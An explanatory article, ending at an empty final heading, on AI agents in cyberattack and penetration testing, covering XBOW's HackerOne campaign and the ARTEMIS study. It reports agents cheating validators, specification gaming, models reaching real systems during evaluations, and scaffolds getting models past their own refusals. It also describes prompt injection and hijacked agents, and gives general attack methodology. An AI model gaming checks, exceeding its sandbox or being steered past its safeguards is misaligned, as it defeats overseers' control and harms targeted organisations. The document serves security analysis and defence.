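# Cybersecurity risks from autonomous AI agents and AI-driven penetration testing

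## AI agents, penetration tests and agent swarms

Cybersecurity is the practice of protecting computers, networks and data from unauthorized use. For most of its history, both attack and defence depended on skilled people to find weaknesses, work out how to use them and decide what to do once inside a system. AI agents can now do much of that work. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can act, see the result and act again. Companies use agents to look for weaknesses in their own systems, and attackers use them to break into other people's. Most of these weaknesses, and most of the terms used to describe this work, existed before AI agents.

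### Vulnerabilities, exploits and credentials

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. The *vulnerability* glossary entry from NIST, the US standards institute, also covers weaknesses in an organisation's procedures and internal controls. This broader definition is useful because many intrusions need no programming error. *Common cyber attacks* (2016), a white paper from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), separates flaws from features that attackers misuse, such as macros in Microsoft Office documents, and from user error, such as leaving a default password unchanged.

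An exploit is code, or a series of actions, that uses a vulnerability. A patch is the software maker's fix. A zero-day is a vulnerability the maker doesn't know about, so no patch exists yet. In 2016 the NCSC put the market price of a zero-day at hundreds of thousands of pounds, which mostly limited them to well-funded attackers. But once a flaw becomes public, other people write reusable attacks for it, and within days these may be available as a cheap tool that anyone can download. An unpatched machine can therefore be at greater risk after the maker publishes a fix than before.

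A credential is anything that proves an identity to a computer, such as a user name and password or the secret key one program uses to log in to another. An attacker with a working credential can log in without using an exploit.

### A fictional intrusion

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATT&CK, a catalogue that currently lists fifteen tactics used by attackers. Five stages are enough to follow a hypothetical attack on a furniture maker with 200 employees.

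The attacker starts with reconnaissance, or gathering information. The attacker finds names and job titles on the firm's website and its employees' LinkedIn profiles. A scan of the firm's internet addresses reveals a remote-login page that displays its software's version number. That version is eight months old and has a serious flaw that the maker has since patched.

Next, the attacker uses a public exploit for that flaw to get into the server behind the login page. The attacker can now run commands there, but only with the limited rights of the program that serves the page. To get higher privileges, the attacker finds a maintenance task that runs with administrator rights from a file that any account on the server can edit. The attacker changes the file and becomes administrator of this one server. The NCSC calls an administrator's account "an attacker's Holy Grail", since it allows the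 holder to install tools, switch off monitoring and try to get into other machines.

Lateral movement means going from one compromised machine or account to others in the same organisation. On the server, the attacker finds the backup service's saved password. The IT manager used the same password on the file server and in the accounts department, so the attacker can log in there too. In the records, this looks like the backup service's usual nightly connection. The last stage is theft or damage. The attacker steals copies of the designs and customer records, encrypts the originals and demands money for the key.

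No step in this story involved a zero-day, and no single weakness would have been enough for the attack to succeed. Real attacks are less orderly. The attacker must do reconnaissance again on each new machine, and a persistent attacker repeats the stages many times, hiding traces and leaving a way back in.

### Scanners and penetration testers

The furniture maker could have looked for these weaknesses first. The cheap way is to use a vulnerability scanner, a program that contacts each machine, records which software and version responds, and checks them against a database of known flaws. The NCSC's *Vulnerability scanning tools and services* recommends scanning at least once a month, since a scanner can make thousands of checks much faster than a person. But scanners lack depth. Network scanners generally cannot navigate a web application, and web application scanners need careful tuning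 to the particular site. Scanners also raise many false alarms.

A penetration test is an expensive way to find a system's weaknesses, in which testers attack the system with authorisation and report what they find. NIST set out the usual procedure in a 2008 technical guide. In the planning phase, the testers and the client agree on rules and goals, and management approves the test before anyone touches a system. In the discovery phase, the testers do the same reconnaissance as an attacker and compare what they find with lists of known flaws and their own experience. In the attack phase, they exploit vulnerabilities to confirm that they exist, whereas a scanner checks only whether they might exist. If one exploit fails, the testers try another. If one works, they return to discovery and use the new access to look further. They report throughout the process.

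Penetration tests differ from scans mainly in how they combine findings. According to NIST, most penetration tests look for combinations of vulnerabilities that together give more access than any one of them. A scanner would very likely have flagged the furniture maker's old login software and, if given its own password, might have listed the editable maintenance file as a separate finding. Unlike a scanner, a tester would also have tried the backup password on the file server and told the firm what an attacker could reach that way.

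Penetration testing takes time and great expertise, and it can damage the systems under test. An AI agent can try something and change course based on the result, as a human tester does, but at a speed closer to an automated scanner's. This combination appeals to attackers as well as to users of tools such as XBOW, an AI penetration tester that has looked for flaws on HackerOne, a platform where companies pay outsiders to report vulnerabilities.

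### How an agent works

A language model alone takes in text and produces text. Given a description of the furniture maker's server, it could describe an attack but could not carry it out. The scaffold is ordinary software around the model that lets it act. It gives the model a goal, a list of tools and a record of events so far. When the model's output contains a tool request in a fixed format, the scaffold runs the tool, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. This repeats until the model's output marks the task as finished or the scaffold reaches a limit on time or money.

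*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) divides one turn of this loop into eight stages: perceiving the request, retrieving information, reasoning, planning, choosing an action, executing it, observing the result and reflecting on it. Simple agents skip some of these stages, while others may repeat the steps of choosing, executing and observing dozens of times as they work through a single plan.

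An agent's tools determine what it can do. A shell, which is a text interface to the operating system, lets the agent run any program its account is permitted to run. It can then probe a network, or write code, run it, read the error message and correct the code. A browser lets the agent read web pages, fill in forms and press buttons, and if the user is already logged in to an email account or a bank, the agent acts there as the user. Read access to files lets it look for flaws in source code and for passwords that people have left in configuration files. Write access lets it change how other programs behave and keep notes that outlast the session.

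Notes are important because a long intrusion produces more text than a model can take in at once. PentestGPT, an early research system in the survey, keeps a tree of tasks so that the agent can keep track of its progress. Another remedy is to divide the work among several agents. Shahriar and colleagues found that in the most common arrangement, a planner breaks up the goal and one or more executors carry out the parts. Some agents can also start sub-agents of their own. An agent swarm is many agents working in parallel on related goals, with or without a coordinator. A swarm is faster, but it is harder to find out afterwards why it did something.

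Shahriar and colleagues reviewed 274 papers and concluded that the offensive power of these systems comes from the scaffold rather than from the model, which often refuses the same task when a person requests it directly. This may already be out of date with regard to the models' skill, since many of the papers describe models much less capable than those of late 2026. The finding is still useful as a warning about refusals, because a model that declines to plan a break-in in conversation may carry out the separate steps of one inside a scaffold.

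The survey also grades systems by how much they do without human approval, from level 0, where the system only makes recommendations, to level 3, where it plans and executes the whole task. The same model can operate at either level. Attacking agents tend to rank higher than defending ones, which often have to wait for a person to approve their actions.

### Three ways an agent can do harm

The simplest danger is an agent directed by an attacker, who chooses the target and supplies the tools. In September 2026, software makers were issuing patches at a record rate, but there was still no matching rise in attacks. By late November, the NCSC had observed "a marked rise", according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). Organisations in several sectors were reporting attackers who used scaffolds that security testers had written for their own work. The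 agency added that none of the weaknesses involved was new. Victims have much the same defences against such an agent as against a human intruder, but less time to use them.

A second danger is that an attacker hijacks someone else's agent. One method is prompt injection, which means planting text that the agent will read and obey as an instruction. Another is to compromise a tool the agent uses. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote with its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, describes a purchasing agent with broad access to a company's email, contracts and payments. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent relies on, and through it gains the agent's powers to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent took each action. The harm in this example depends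 mostly on how much access the company had given the agent.

An agent can also exceed its task without an attacker's involvement. In January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation distinguished the risks of hostile input from the risk that models harm security without it, in *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*. The Australian Cyber Security Centre gives the example of an agent with the goal of keeping a system running as much as possible, which might disable security updates because they require a restart. Researchers call this specification gaming: the agent meets the goal as written but defeats its purpose. In more serious cases over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials, according to *AI is set to help cyber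 attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). Whoever runs the agent is primarily responsible for preventing this, and has to keep it in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to stop a program from reaching other systems, and check that the isolation works.

These categories can overlap. In another of the Australian agency's examples, a malicious employee tells a maintenance agent to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. Nobody hacked the agent, and it did what a user told it to do. The fault was that its permissions let any user give that order. All of these cases may also look alike at first to the affected organisation, which sees an unfamiliar process using a valid password at night.

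### Why the number of attempts matters

Suppose that one attempt at a break-in succeeds with probability p, and so fails with probability 1 − p. If n attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one has no bearing on the others, then all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 50% after 69 attempts, 63% after 100, and 95% after 300. As a rule of thumb, reaching 95% takes about 3/p attempts, where p is the chance of success per attempt. To limit the overall risk from 300 attempts to 5%, a defender would have to reduce the chance per attempt from one in 100 to about one in 6,000.

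The same arithmetic has always applied to human attackers, but skilled hours are scarce, so they had to ration their attempts. Agents need far less skilled labour per attempt. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC judged it unlikely that AI would fundamentally change what hostile actors are after, and highly likely that it would increase their speed, scale and efficiency. The 1% is only an example, and the true figure is changing. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the NCSC urged organisations on 1 December 2026 to reassess their risk after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test that Britain's AI Security Institute had built.

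The formula's weak point is its assumption that attempts are independent. The problem can be seen in pass@k, the success rate given k attempts, which researchers often report when they test agents. On a set of 100 test tasks, an agent with a 20% chance of solving each task on every try will solve about 89 of them within ten tries. An agent that always solves the same 20 tasks and never the other 80 has the same average on a single try, but it will still have solved only 20 after ten tries.

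Real targets often share their defences in this way. Organisations commonly set up hundreds of office computers from one master copy, making them so alike that the NCSC allows a scan of one to stand for the rest. If the master copy has a 1% chance of containing a flaw an agent can use, an attack on 300 such machines has a 1% chance of succeeding, but success compromises all 300. If each machine instead had an independent 1% chance of containing such a flaw, the attack would have a 95% chance of compromising at least one. The average loss is three machines in both cases. Defenders also learn from the traces failed attempts leave, and may block the source after dozens of odd logins.

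Sharing among the agents has the opposite effect, and probably a larger one. If an intrusion has four steps and an agent succeeds at each 30% of the time, an agent working alone completes all four with a probability of 0.3^4, or 0.8%. Among 80 agents that each start from scratch, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 48%. If the 80 instead share what they find, such as passwords, twenty can try the first step, the next twenty can start from the furthest point the first group reached, and so on. The chance of completing the intrusion then rises to 99.7%, with agents no more skilful than before. CBS News' September 2026 explainer *What is an "AI swarm"* identified this exchange of information as the thing to worry about. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* documents that the roughly 700 OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging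 Face in July 2026 had set up elaborate communication infrastructure.

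## XBOW on the HackerOne bug bounty platform

XBOW tests web applications. Oege de Moor, who had led research and development at the code-hosting company GitHub, founded the startup of the same name that sells it. XBOW makes many low-cost attempts on systems whose owners have invited attacks. In June 2025 it reached first place on HackerOne's US leaderboard, and the company announced, in a post that TechSpot reproduced, that "the #1 hacker in the US is an AI". The ranking is not in doubt, but people dispute what it means, and most of the figures they argue over come from XBOW.

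### A coordinator and many short-lived agents

A test begins with a web address. The customer can add passwords, documentation or source code, and XBOW generally gets further with more of these. It first maps the target's pages, forms and ways of logging in. One customer expected 15 to 30 endpoints, the addresses at which an application accepts requests, but XBOW says the map showed 530. A coordinator then decides what to test and in what order, and gives narrow goals to thousands of agents that attack in parallel.

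The coordinator runs for the whole test, but each agent starts with an empty record and works only briefly. In *We Ran 1,060 Autonomous Attacks. Here's What the Industry Gets Wrong*, XBOW researcher Albert Ziegler (2026) explains that this stops errors from building up. He estimates that a typical agent's task would take a human about half an hour. If one agent reaches a dead end, another starts afresh and may take a different path.

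If an attack has 20 steps and an agent that cannot recover from mistakes gets each step right 95% of the time, the agent has a 36% chance (0.95^20) of completing the attack. If a fresh agent can retry each failed step once, the chance of success rises to 99.75% per step and 95% for the whole attack. In Ziegler's example, XBOW took 48 steps to turn a low-severity flaw into a way of reading a file on the server one byte at a time. But retrying only helps if something reliably detects that a step has failed, and language models are poor judges of their own results.

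### Validators

An AI agent's vulnerability report is a hypothesis, because a language model can describe a nonexistent flaw about as plausibly as a real one. The agent can be wrong even when it can run commands. In the conference talk *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt (2025), a New York University professor who works at XBOW, showed an agent that claimed to have read the target's password file. Because of a misplaced quotation mark, it had read its own machine's password file instead. Dolan-Gavitt's remedy is to require evidence from the agent and check it with ordinary code.

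The most reliable check uses a canary, a random string planted where no outsider should be able to read it. An agent that returns the string must have gained access. XBOW's *Validate results with canary tokens* describes giving the coordinator only the canary's location and a cryptographic fingerprint of the string, so that an agent can't copy the answer from its instructions.

Canaries usually need the owner's cooperation, which a bug bounty hunter doesn't have, so the check depends on the kind of flaw. Cross-site scripting lets an attacker run a script in another visitor's browser, so the validator opens the page in a real browser and looks for the script's effect. SQL injection lets an attacker send commands to a site's database. To test for this, the agent supplies one request that should make the database pause briefly and another that should make it pause for longer, and the validator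 replays both and times them. XBOW's *Why LLMs Hallucinate Vulnerabilities* describes a case in Z-Push, an open-source server that synchronises email with phones. An agent suspected SQL injection from odd login behaviour, and the system reported it only after the delays proved consistent.

Agents found ways to cheat, since fooling a validator is often easier than finding a new vulnerability. One early validator for cross-site scripting didn't check what kind of address it was opening. An agent gave it a script instead of a web address, and the browser ran the script even though the target site wasn't vulnerable. Dolan-Gavitt's team also had to choose how strict to make the validators. Accepting one well-known system file as proof of unauthorised file access will let through more false claims, while requiring a working program that can fetch any file will reject more real flaws.

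Even a canary check can accept a false finding. Many home storage devices let users read every file by design, so an agent can retrieve the canary string without having found a flaw. In June 2025, XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* stated that some validators used a language model. By December 2026, the product used fixed checks to confirm findings in every class of flaw on general release, and it labelled the classes still in preview.

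### The arithmetic of false alarms

All this effort is worthwhile because real vulnerabilities are rare among the things an agent might report. Suppose agents put forward 1,000 candidate findings, of which 5 are real. A check passes 90% of the real ones, which is 4.5 on average. It also wrongly passes 5% of the other 995, or about 50. Only about 8% of the resulting reports are then true. In general, if r is the share of candidates that are real, d the share of real ones that the check detects, and f the share of false ones that it wrongly passes, then

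share of reports that are true = r·d / (r·d + (1 − r)·f)

| Real flaws detected | False-alarm rate | True reports | False reports | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 4.5 | 49.8 | 8% |
| 100% | 5% | 5.0 | 49.8 | 9% |
| 90% | 1% | 4.5 | 10.0 | 31% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 4.5 | 1.0 | 82% |

Catching every real flaw barely raises the share of reports that are true, whereas cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.1% makes most of them true. Dolan-Gavitt illustrated the same effect with a medical test that is 99% accurate. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, only about 1% of those who test positive are ill.

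Repeated attempts make false reports more likely. Before the leaderboard campaign, XBOW searched web applications from Docker Hub, a public library of packaged software, and attacked each one 100 times for each of several kinds of flaw. If each attempt on a flawless application has an independent 5% chance of producing a false report, the chance of at least one in 100 attempts is over 99%. If the chance per attempt is 0.1%, it is about 10%. An agent that makes many attempts therefore needs a very good validator. The Docker Hub search led to 174 reports to software maintainers, with about 650 more findings waiting. Dolan-Gavitt said that the hardest part to automate was finding the maintainers and sending them reports.

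False alarms mostly burden the people who receive them. The software company Elastic received more than 1,390 reports through HackerOne in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined, and Elastic's *Agents vs. agents* notes that each still needed a person's attention. Elastic built an AI agent to help sort them. Attackers have less need for a validator because they can try an exploit and see whether it gets them in. A failed attempt uses some computing time and may leave a trace in the target's logs.

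In CyberScoop's *Is XBOW’s success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?*, De Moor gave a false-positive rate of 0 to 10%, depending on the kind of flaw. He presumably meant the share of XBOW's findings that turn out to be false. If he had meant the share of false candidates that pass the check, a 10% rate would make about 96% of the findings wrong when flaws are as rare as in the example. Under either reading, the company's phrase "zero false positives", which it still used in 2026, describes its goal better than its 2025 record.

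### The 104 challenges

XBOW (2024) announced its first public results in July 2024, reporting that its tool had solved 75% of 543 web security challenges from established training providers. Solutions to such challenges circulate online, and a model may have been trained on them. The company therefore had several penetration testing firms write 104 new challenges. Solving one means retrieving a hidden string called a flag.

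XBOW then hired five professional testers (one principal, one staff, two senior and one junior) and gave them 40 hours to solve as many of the 104 challenges as they could. The principal tester, Federico Muttis, who had more than 20 years' experience, solved 85%. XBOW also solved 85%, in 28 minutes and without human help. The staff tester came next with 59%. Together, the five testers solved 87.5%, according to XBOW. That is 91 challenges, only three more than the 88 Muttis solved alone. Muttis did best on the hardest challenges, followed by XBOW, which beat all five testers on the easy and medium ones.

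XBOW's 28 minutes can't be compared directly with the testers' 40 hours, because 40 hours was the time they were given, and the company didn't publish how soon Muttis solved his 88 exercises. XBOW also runs many agents at once, so its time depends on computing power as well as skill. The comparison covered only five people and one set of exercises, and the company that ran it was selling XBOW. The exercises also left out much of a tester's job. Each contained a flaw and had a clear sign of success, whereas a tester on a real site doesn't know whether there is a flaw to find. A later trial compared an agent called ARTEMIS with ten professionals on a university network, which was closer to ordinary working conditions.

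Still, matching an expert on unseen problems was a strong result for 2024, and Muttis said he was shocked by it. The same test would be much weaker evidence today, because XBOW released the 104 challenges publicly in September 2024 and newer models may have trained on the solutions.

### From 1,060 reports to first place

HackerOne hosts hundreds of thousands of possible targets, too many for a startup to attack them all. XBOW used language models and some manual work to turn each programme's rules into a list of permitted sites. It made mistakes, and one programme that banned automatic scanners removed XBOW. Software then scored the sites on signs such as their technology, login forms, protective filters and number of reachable endpoints. It also compared text and screenshots to find near-identical copies of a site, because a flaw in one copy probably exists in the others.

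People therefore built the system that chose the targets, and XBOW's security staff checked every report before submission because HackerOne's policy on automated tools required human review. The company says the staff took no part in finding or exploiting the flaws. It hasn't published how many findings they rejected, so outsiders can't judge how well the validators worked.

By late June 2025 XBOW had submitted nearly 1,060 reports, with these outcomes:

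| Outcome | Reports |
|---|---|
| Resolved: the company fixed the flaw | 130 |
| Triaged: the company accepted the report but had not fixed the flaw | 303 |
| New | 33 |
| Awaiting review | 125 |
| Duplicate of another report | 208 |
| Informative: noted, with no action needed | 209 |
| Not applicable | 36 |

These add up to 1,044, so the company's post leaves about 16 reports unexplained. Companies had accepted 433 reports, or 41% of the total and 49% of the 886 they had decided on. Most of the duplicates were probably real flaws that someone else had reported first, and counting them as correct raises the second figure to 72%. The company also claims in the post that programme owners confirmed every submission as a real security issue. This contradicts its own figures, since owners had not yet judged 158 reports and 245 had ended as informative or not applicable.

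XBOW blamed many of the informative reports on programme rules that exclude other companies' software or certain kinds of flaw. This is plausible and would explain why results differed so much between companies. In a Hacker News discussion, a commenter counted 22 valid reports out of 24 closed ones at Disney, and 3 out of 43 at AT&T. Dolan-Gavitt replied there with the same explanation. But reading the rules is part of a bug hunter's job, and reports of excluded flaws are of little use to a programme.

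For the 90 days before the post, XBOW listed 54 critical reports, 242 high, 524 medium and 65 low, so a third were critical or high. These 885 reports are about twice as many as companies had ever accepted from XBOW, so they must include duplicates and reports that companies had rejected or not yet judged. The average severity of the accepted reports may have been higher or lower. XBOW made at least one clearly important finding, a previously unknown flaw in GlobalProtect, remote-access software from the security company Palo Alto Networks. The flaw affected more than 2,000 machines.

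*An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*, a notice from Dolan-Gavitt's university, NYU Tandon, gives a much lower total of 285 vulnerabilities reported by XBOW. The notice is undated and doesn't break the number down, and 285 matches none of XBOW's categories. It could be an earlier count or the number of valid reports in a single quarter. It could also be a mistake, since the notice names Dolan-Gavitt, rather than de Moor, as XBOW's leader. XBOW's own figures are more useful because they are more detailed. It had submitted about 1,060 reports by late June 2025, and companies had accepted 433 of them.

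### What the leaderboard counted

HackerOne ranks hackers by reputation points. According to HackerOne's *Reputation*, an accepted report earns 7 points. If the company pays a bounty, the hacker gets another 10 to 50, depending on how the payment compares with that programme's average. A hacker loses no points for an informative report, but loses 5 for one that the company closes as not applicable, unless the hacker withdraws it first.

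These rules favour volume. Eight accepted reports without a bounty earn 56 points, almost as many as the 57 for a single report with a bounty in the top band. Wrong guesses also lose few points. XBOW's 209 informative reports would have lost it no points, and its staff had withdrawn most of the 36 that were not applicable. HackerOne acknowledged in *Expanding Reputation* that the points could hide the difference between quality and quantity, and it introduced two averages to correct for this. Signal is the average reputation per report, and Impact is the average reputation per bounty, on a scale from 0 to 50.

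XBOW's points total was nearly 25% above that of the nearest human, but its average was unremarkable. Michiel Prins, a co-founder of HackerOne, told CyberScoop that XBOW had a score of around 17, which reflected a focus on flaws of low to medium severity. This score is almost certainly its Impact. A bounty somewhat below a programme's average earns 15 points and one above the average earns at least 25, so a score of 17 suggests mostly modest payments. The score may slightly understate XBOW's performance, because HackerOne gives the minimum of 10 points for each of the first ten bounties a programme pays.

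XBOW also faced less competition than its rank implies. XBOW says most of its 303 triaged reports went to vulnerability disclosure programmes, which accept reports but usually pay nothing. Several people in the Hacker News discussion argued that hackers who earn their living from bounties have little reason to work on these programmes, so easy flaws remain unreported. HackerOne gives no points for reports to its most basic type of disclosure programme, so some of XBOW's reports may not have helped its rank.

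The other contestants were mostly individuals, while XBOW had investors, engineers and servers that could run all night. HackerOne accepted this objection and soon split the leaderboard into one list for individual researchers and another for companies and AI-powered groups.

### Flaws in business logic

Prins's main criticism was that tools like XBOW "excel in volume" but not yet in business impact. He was thinking of flaws in business logic, where every part of a program works as written but the process as a whole allows something its developers never intended. Suppose the furniture maker's website gives customers store credit when they order and lets them cancel the order later. If the site doesn't take the credit back, a customer can collect it for nothing. Each page works as written, so a tester has to understand what the company meant to allow to notice the flaw.

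HackerOne's *Hacking in the Age of AI* lists the flaws that AI tools found consistently, all of which have predictable signs, including cross-site scripting. It credits individual researchers with most of the high-impact flaws worldwide. HackerOne sells access to those researchers and has an interest in their staying useful, but XBOW's design is consistent with the article's account. XBOW's agents can make many attempts only where a validator can sort the results, and nobody can write a general check for whether a shop intended what its site allows. Casey Ellis, the founder of the rival platform Bugcrowd, said the flaws such tools find vary widely in impact but are all easy to test for and easy to confirm by program.

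People can narrow this gap by telling the system what should be secret. Dolan-Gavitt's team planted canaries by hand in private areas of Redmine, a project management program, and an agent then found a way around Redmine's access rules. This method works for flaws that expose information, but it would not have caught the store credit flaw, which leaks no secret.

XBOW outscored every human on the US list under the list's own rules, but the Impact score suggests it wasn't the best hacker in the country. That distinction may matter less to people defending websites than to those who argued about the ranking. An old flaw, an editable file and a reused password were enough to compromise the furniture maker in the earlier example. A tool that finds simple flaws cheaply on thousands of sites would be as useful to criminals as to defenders. XBOW was not yet cheap in mid-2025. De Moor told CyberScoop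 that its bounties did not cover the cost of running it.

### XBOW's replies and its move to paying customers

De Moor rejected the claim that XBOW found only shallow flaws and promised examples of harder ones. He also argued that people chose only the target and the settings, and that the system carried out the test itself. This fairly describes a penetration test, since human testers don't choose their targets either.

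The International AI Safety Report, an assessment by more than 100 experts, had concluded that AI systems could not yet reliably carry out long, multi-stage attacks. In March 2026, Ziegler replied that XBOW did so every day, and that the report had assessed general-purpose models without a specialised scaffold. He conceded that the report was about whole intrusions, including lateral movement and data theft, whereas XBOW works within an agreed scope and stops once it has proved a flaw. His examples are good evidence that a scaffold can keep an AI system on track through a long technical task, but they don't cover what an intruder does after getting in.

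XBOW stopped competing on HackerOne soon after reaching the top. The company's August announcement, *XBOW on HackerOne* (Waisman, 2025), reported that the tool had ranked first worldwide for the second quarter and declared the question of whether an AI could match a human hacker settled. It said the company would now concentrate on testing customers' software before release and use HackerOne mainly to try out experimental features. Nico Waisman, its head of security, added that XBOW was meant to assist human testers and leave them free to look for unusual and application-specific flaws, which are largely the flaws that Prins had said XBOW missed.

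The main attraction for paying customers is being able to test many applications. XBOW's product page cites a large American company that tested 180 in a month. Most firms can afford manual tests only for their most important applications. Testing customers' live systems also requires more restraint than an exercise does, so a separate check reviews each action before it runs, and network-level limits keep the agents inside the agreed scope.

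### Results with the models of 2026

XBOW can swap one language model for another inside the same scaffold, so its tests show how much the model contributes. The company runs its agents on open-source applications frozen at versions with known vulnerabilities and counts how many vulnerabilities the agents miss. Ziegler (2026) reported in *GPT-5.5* that XBOW missed 40% with OpenAI's GPT-5, 18% with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 10% with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. XBOW did better with GPT-5.5 and no source code than with GPT-5 and the source code. This matters for attack as well as defence, because outside attackers usually don't have the source code. The vulnerabilities were already public, and newer models may have read about some of them in training, so the improvement on unknown vulnerabilities could be smaller.

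Shahriar and colleagues credited the scaffold, but XBOW's figures suggest that the model now contributes a great deal too, since changing the model cut the misses to a quarter. Ziegler also reported in March 2026 that GPT-5 had more than doubled XBOW's performance when it replaced earlier models.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which only selected organisations could use at the time, gave a more mixed result. Ziegler (2026), in *Mythos for Offensive Security*, found that XBOW missed 42% fewer flaws with it than with Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when both had the source code. If 18% is the right baseline for Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview missed about 10% without the source code, roughly the same as GPT-5.5. Mythos Preview was exceptionally good at reading code, but losing access to the live site hurt its results more than losing the source code, even though every flaw in the test was visible in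 the code. Ziegler also judged that running GPT-5.5 for longer was often a better use of the same money.

Mythos Preview was weaker at judgment. It tended to overstate the practical importance of its findings, and it sometimes rejected real flaws because the evidence didn't strictly meet its criteria. XBOW also tested how well models could identify which commands were safe to run against a customer's site. Mythos Preview was right 77.8% of the time and Opus 4.6 81.2%. Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model, reached 90.1%, though XBOW had tuned the instructions for it. A model that finds more flaws can therefore be a worse choice for the part of the system that prevents damage. Other security companies had similar experiences that spring. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that they consistently got the best results when experienced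 researchers checked the findings and guided the work.

XBOW added GPT-5.5 to its commercial product in June 2026. Later that year, it announced that it had built a complete chain of exploits for Google's Chrome browser in six days, which could let an attacker take over a Windows computer remotely. The company estimated that the flaws affected a billion users. Such a chain is far harder to build than an exploit for the cross-site scripting flaws that critics had complained about in 2025.

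## ARTEMIS against ten professionals on a university network

Unlike the web applications that XBOW tests, an organisation's network may contain thousands of machines, so a tester has to first choose which ones to examine for flaws. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten professionals, six existing agents and their own new agent, ARTEMIS, test the live computer science network of a large research university. The better of two ARTEMIS versions came second overall.

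### The network, the testers and the scoring

The university's network had about 8,000 hosts (machines with a network address) in 12 subnets (blocks of addresses). Seven subnets were open to the internet, and the other five required a private connection. The university scanned its machines for known flaws every month and had strict patching rules. The researchers planted no flaws, so the total number of flaws was unknown.

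The researchers recruited participants through referrals, security communities and professional organisations, and chose ten based on a questionnaire about their training and past discoveries. Seven had found publicly catalogued vulnerabilities, and one ran a penetration testing firm. Each received $2,000 for about ten hours' work, spread over up to four days. People and agents worked from identical virtual machines and had an account with student privileges.

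Even an otherwise harmless scan can overload a live system, so a researcher watched every agent session and could kill the agent's process, shut down its machine or cut its connection. A member of the university's IT staff watched the network's logs at the same time. No agent went outside the permitted addresses.

Each valid finding earned points for severity, from 1 for mere information to 8 for a critical flaw, plus points for technical complexity. If D is the difficulty of detecting a flaw and E the difficulty of exploiting it, each on a scale from 1 to 10, then

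complexity = D + E if the tester exploited the flaw

complexity = D − 0.2·E if the tester only confirmed that the conditions for it were present

Logging in to a server's management controller with its factory-set password earned 14 points, because the flaw was rated critical with D and E both 3. A critical flaw with D = 2 and E = 8 earned 18 points with a working exploit and 8.4 without one. The scoring rewards difficult work more than an ordinary penetration test does, since testers normally prioritize flaws that are easy to exploit.

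### How ARTEMIS divides the work

ARTEMIS first turns its task into a long, nested to-do list. A supervisor agent works through the list by starting sub-agents, reading their logs and sending them further instructions. The sub-agents are modified copies of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Before each one starts, a separate module writes instructions for its task, including which tools might help and what it must not do. Up to eight sub-agents ran at once, and the average was just under three.

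When the supervisor ends its work with time remaining, the scaffold summarises the progress, clears the record and starts a new session. This kept ARTEMIS running for 16 hours, though the researchers counted only the first ten. Codex on its own stopped after less than 20 minutes, and CyAgent, a research agent, stopped after just under two hours.

A triage module first checks whether each proposed report describes a plausible flaw, lies within the permitted scope and is new. It then tries to reproduce the flaw before assigning a severity and writing the final report. If a check fails, it sends the reasons back to the supervisor. Unlike most of XBOW's validators, the module relies on a language model.

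One version of ARTEMIS used OpenAI's GPT-5 throughout. The other rotated the supervisor role among five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 for the sub-agents.

### Second place overall

| Place | Tester | Reports | Valid | Severity | Complexity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best professional | 13 | 100% | 44 | 67.4 | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS, mixed models | 11 | 82% | 54 | 41.2 | 95.2 |
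| 3 | Second professional | 8 | 100% | 45 | 45.0 | 90.0 |
| 4 | Third professional | 13 | 100% | 64 | 21.8 | 85.8 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 29 | 24.2 | 53.2 |
| 11 | Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 26 | 12.6 | 38.6 |
| 13 | Lowest professional | 3 | 100% | 13 | 12.4 | 25.4 |
| 14 | CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 57% | 13 | 10.6 | 23.6 |
| 15 | CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 12 | 7.4 | 19.4 |

The mixed version found nine valid vulnerabilities, five of them critical, and beat nine of the ten professionals. The critical ones included factory-set passwords on Dell server controllers and shared folders where an intruder could have installed a lasting back door, according to *Conducting The First Live Enterprise Comparison Between Agents and Human Professionals*, a summary by Gray Swan, an AI security company that took part in the study.

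The ranking depends only a little on the scoring formula. The mixed version also came second on severity alone, and third on both complexity and the number of valid findings. But it didn't exploit every flaw it reported. Exploiting all nine would have earned 58 complexity points, and it earned 41.2, so it must have confirmed at least two without exploiting them. These were most likely the outdated remote-login services and a flaw in the DNS servers, both rated critical.

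Three of the six existing agents found nothing. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code and the web-testing research system MAPTA refused the task, and the research system Incalmo got stuck at reconnaissance. ARTEMIS used the same models as Claude Code and MAPTA without any refusals, which is consistent with the survey by Shahriar and colleagues.

The scaffold affected scores too. With GPT-5 as the model, ARTEMIS earned 53.2 points, Codex 38.6 and CyAgent 19.4. On Cybench, a set of short hacking challenges, ARTEMIS barely outscored CyAgent with the same model (48.6% against 45.9%). The scaffold probably helped the model organise a long job on a large network and added little to its knowledge of hacking.

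### Cost per valid finding

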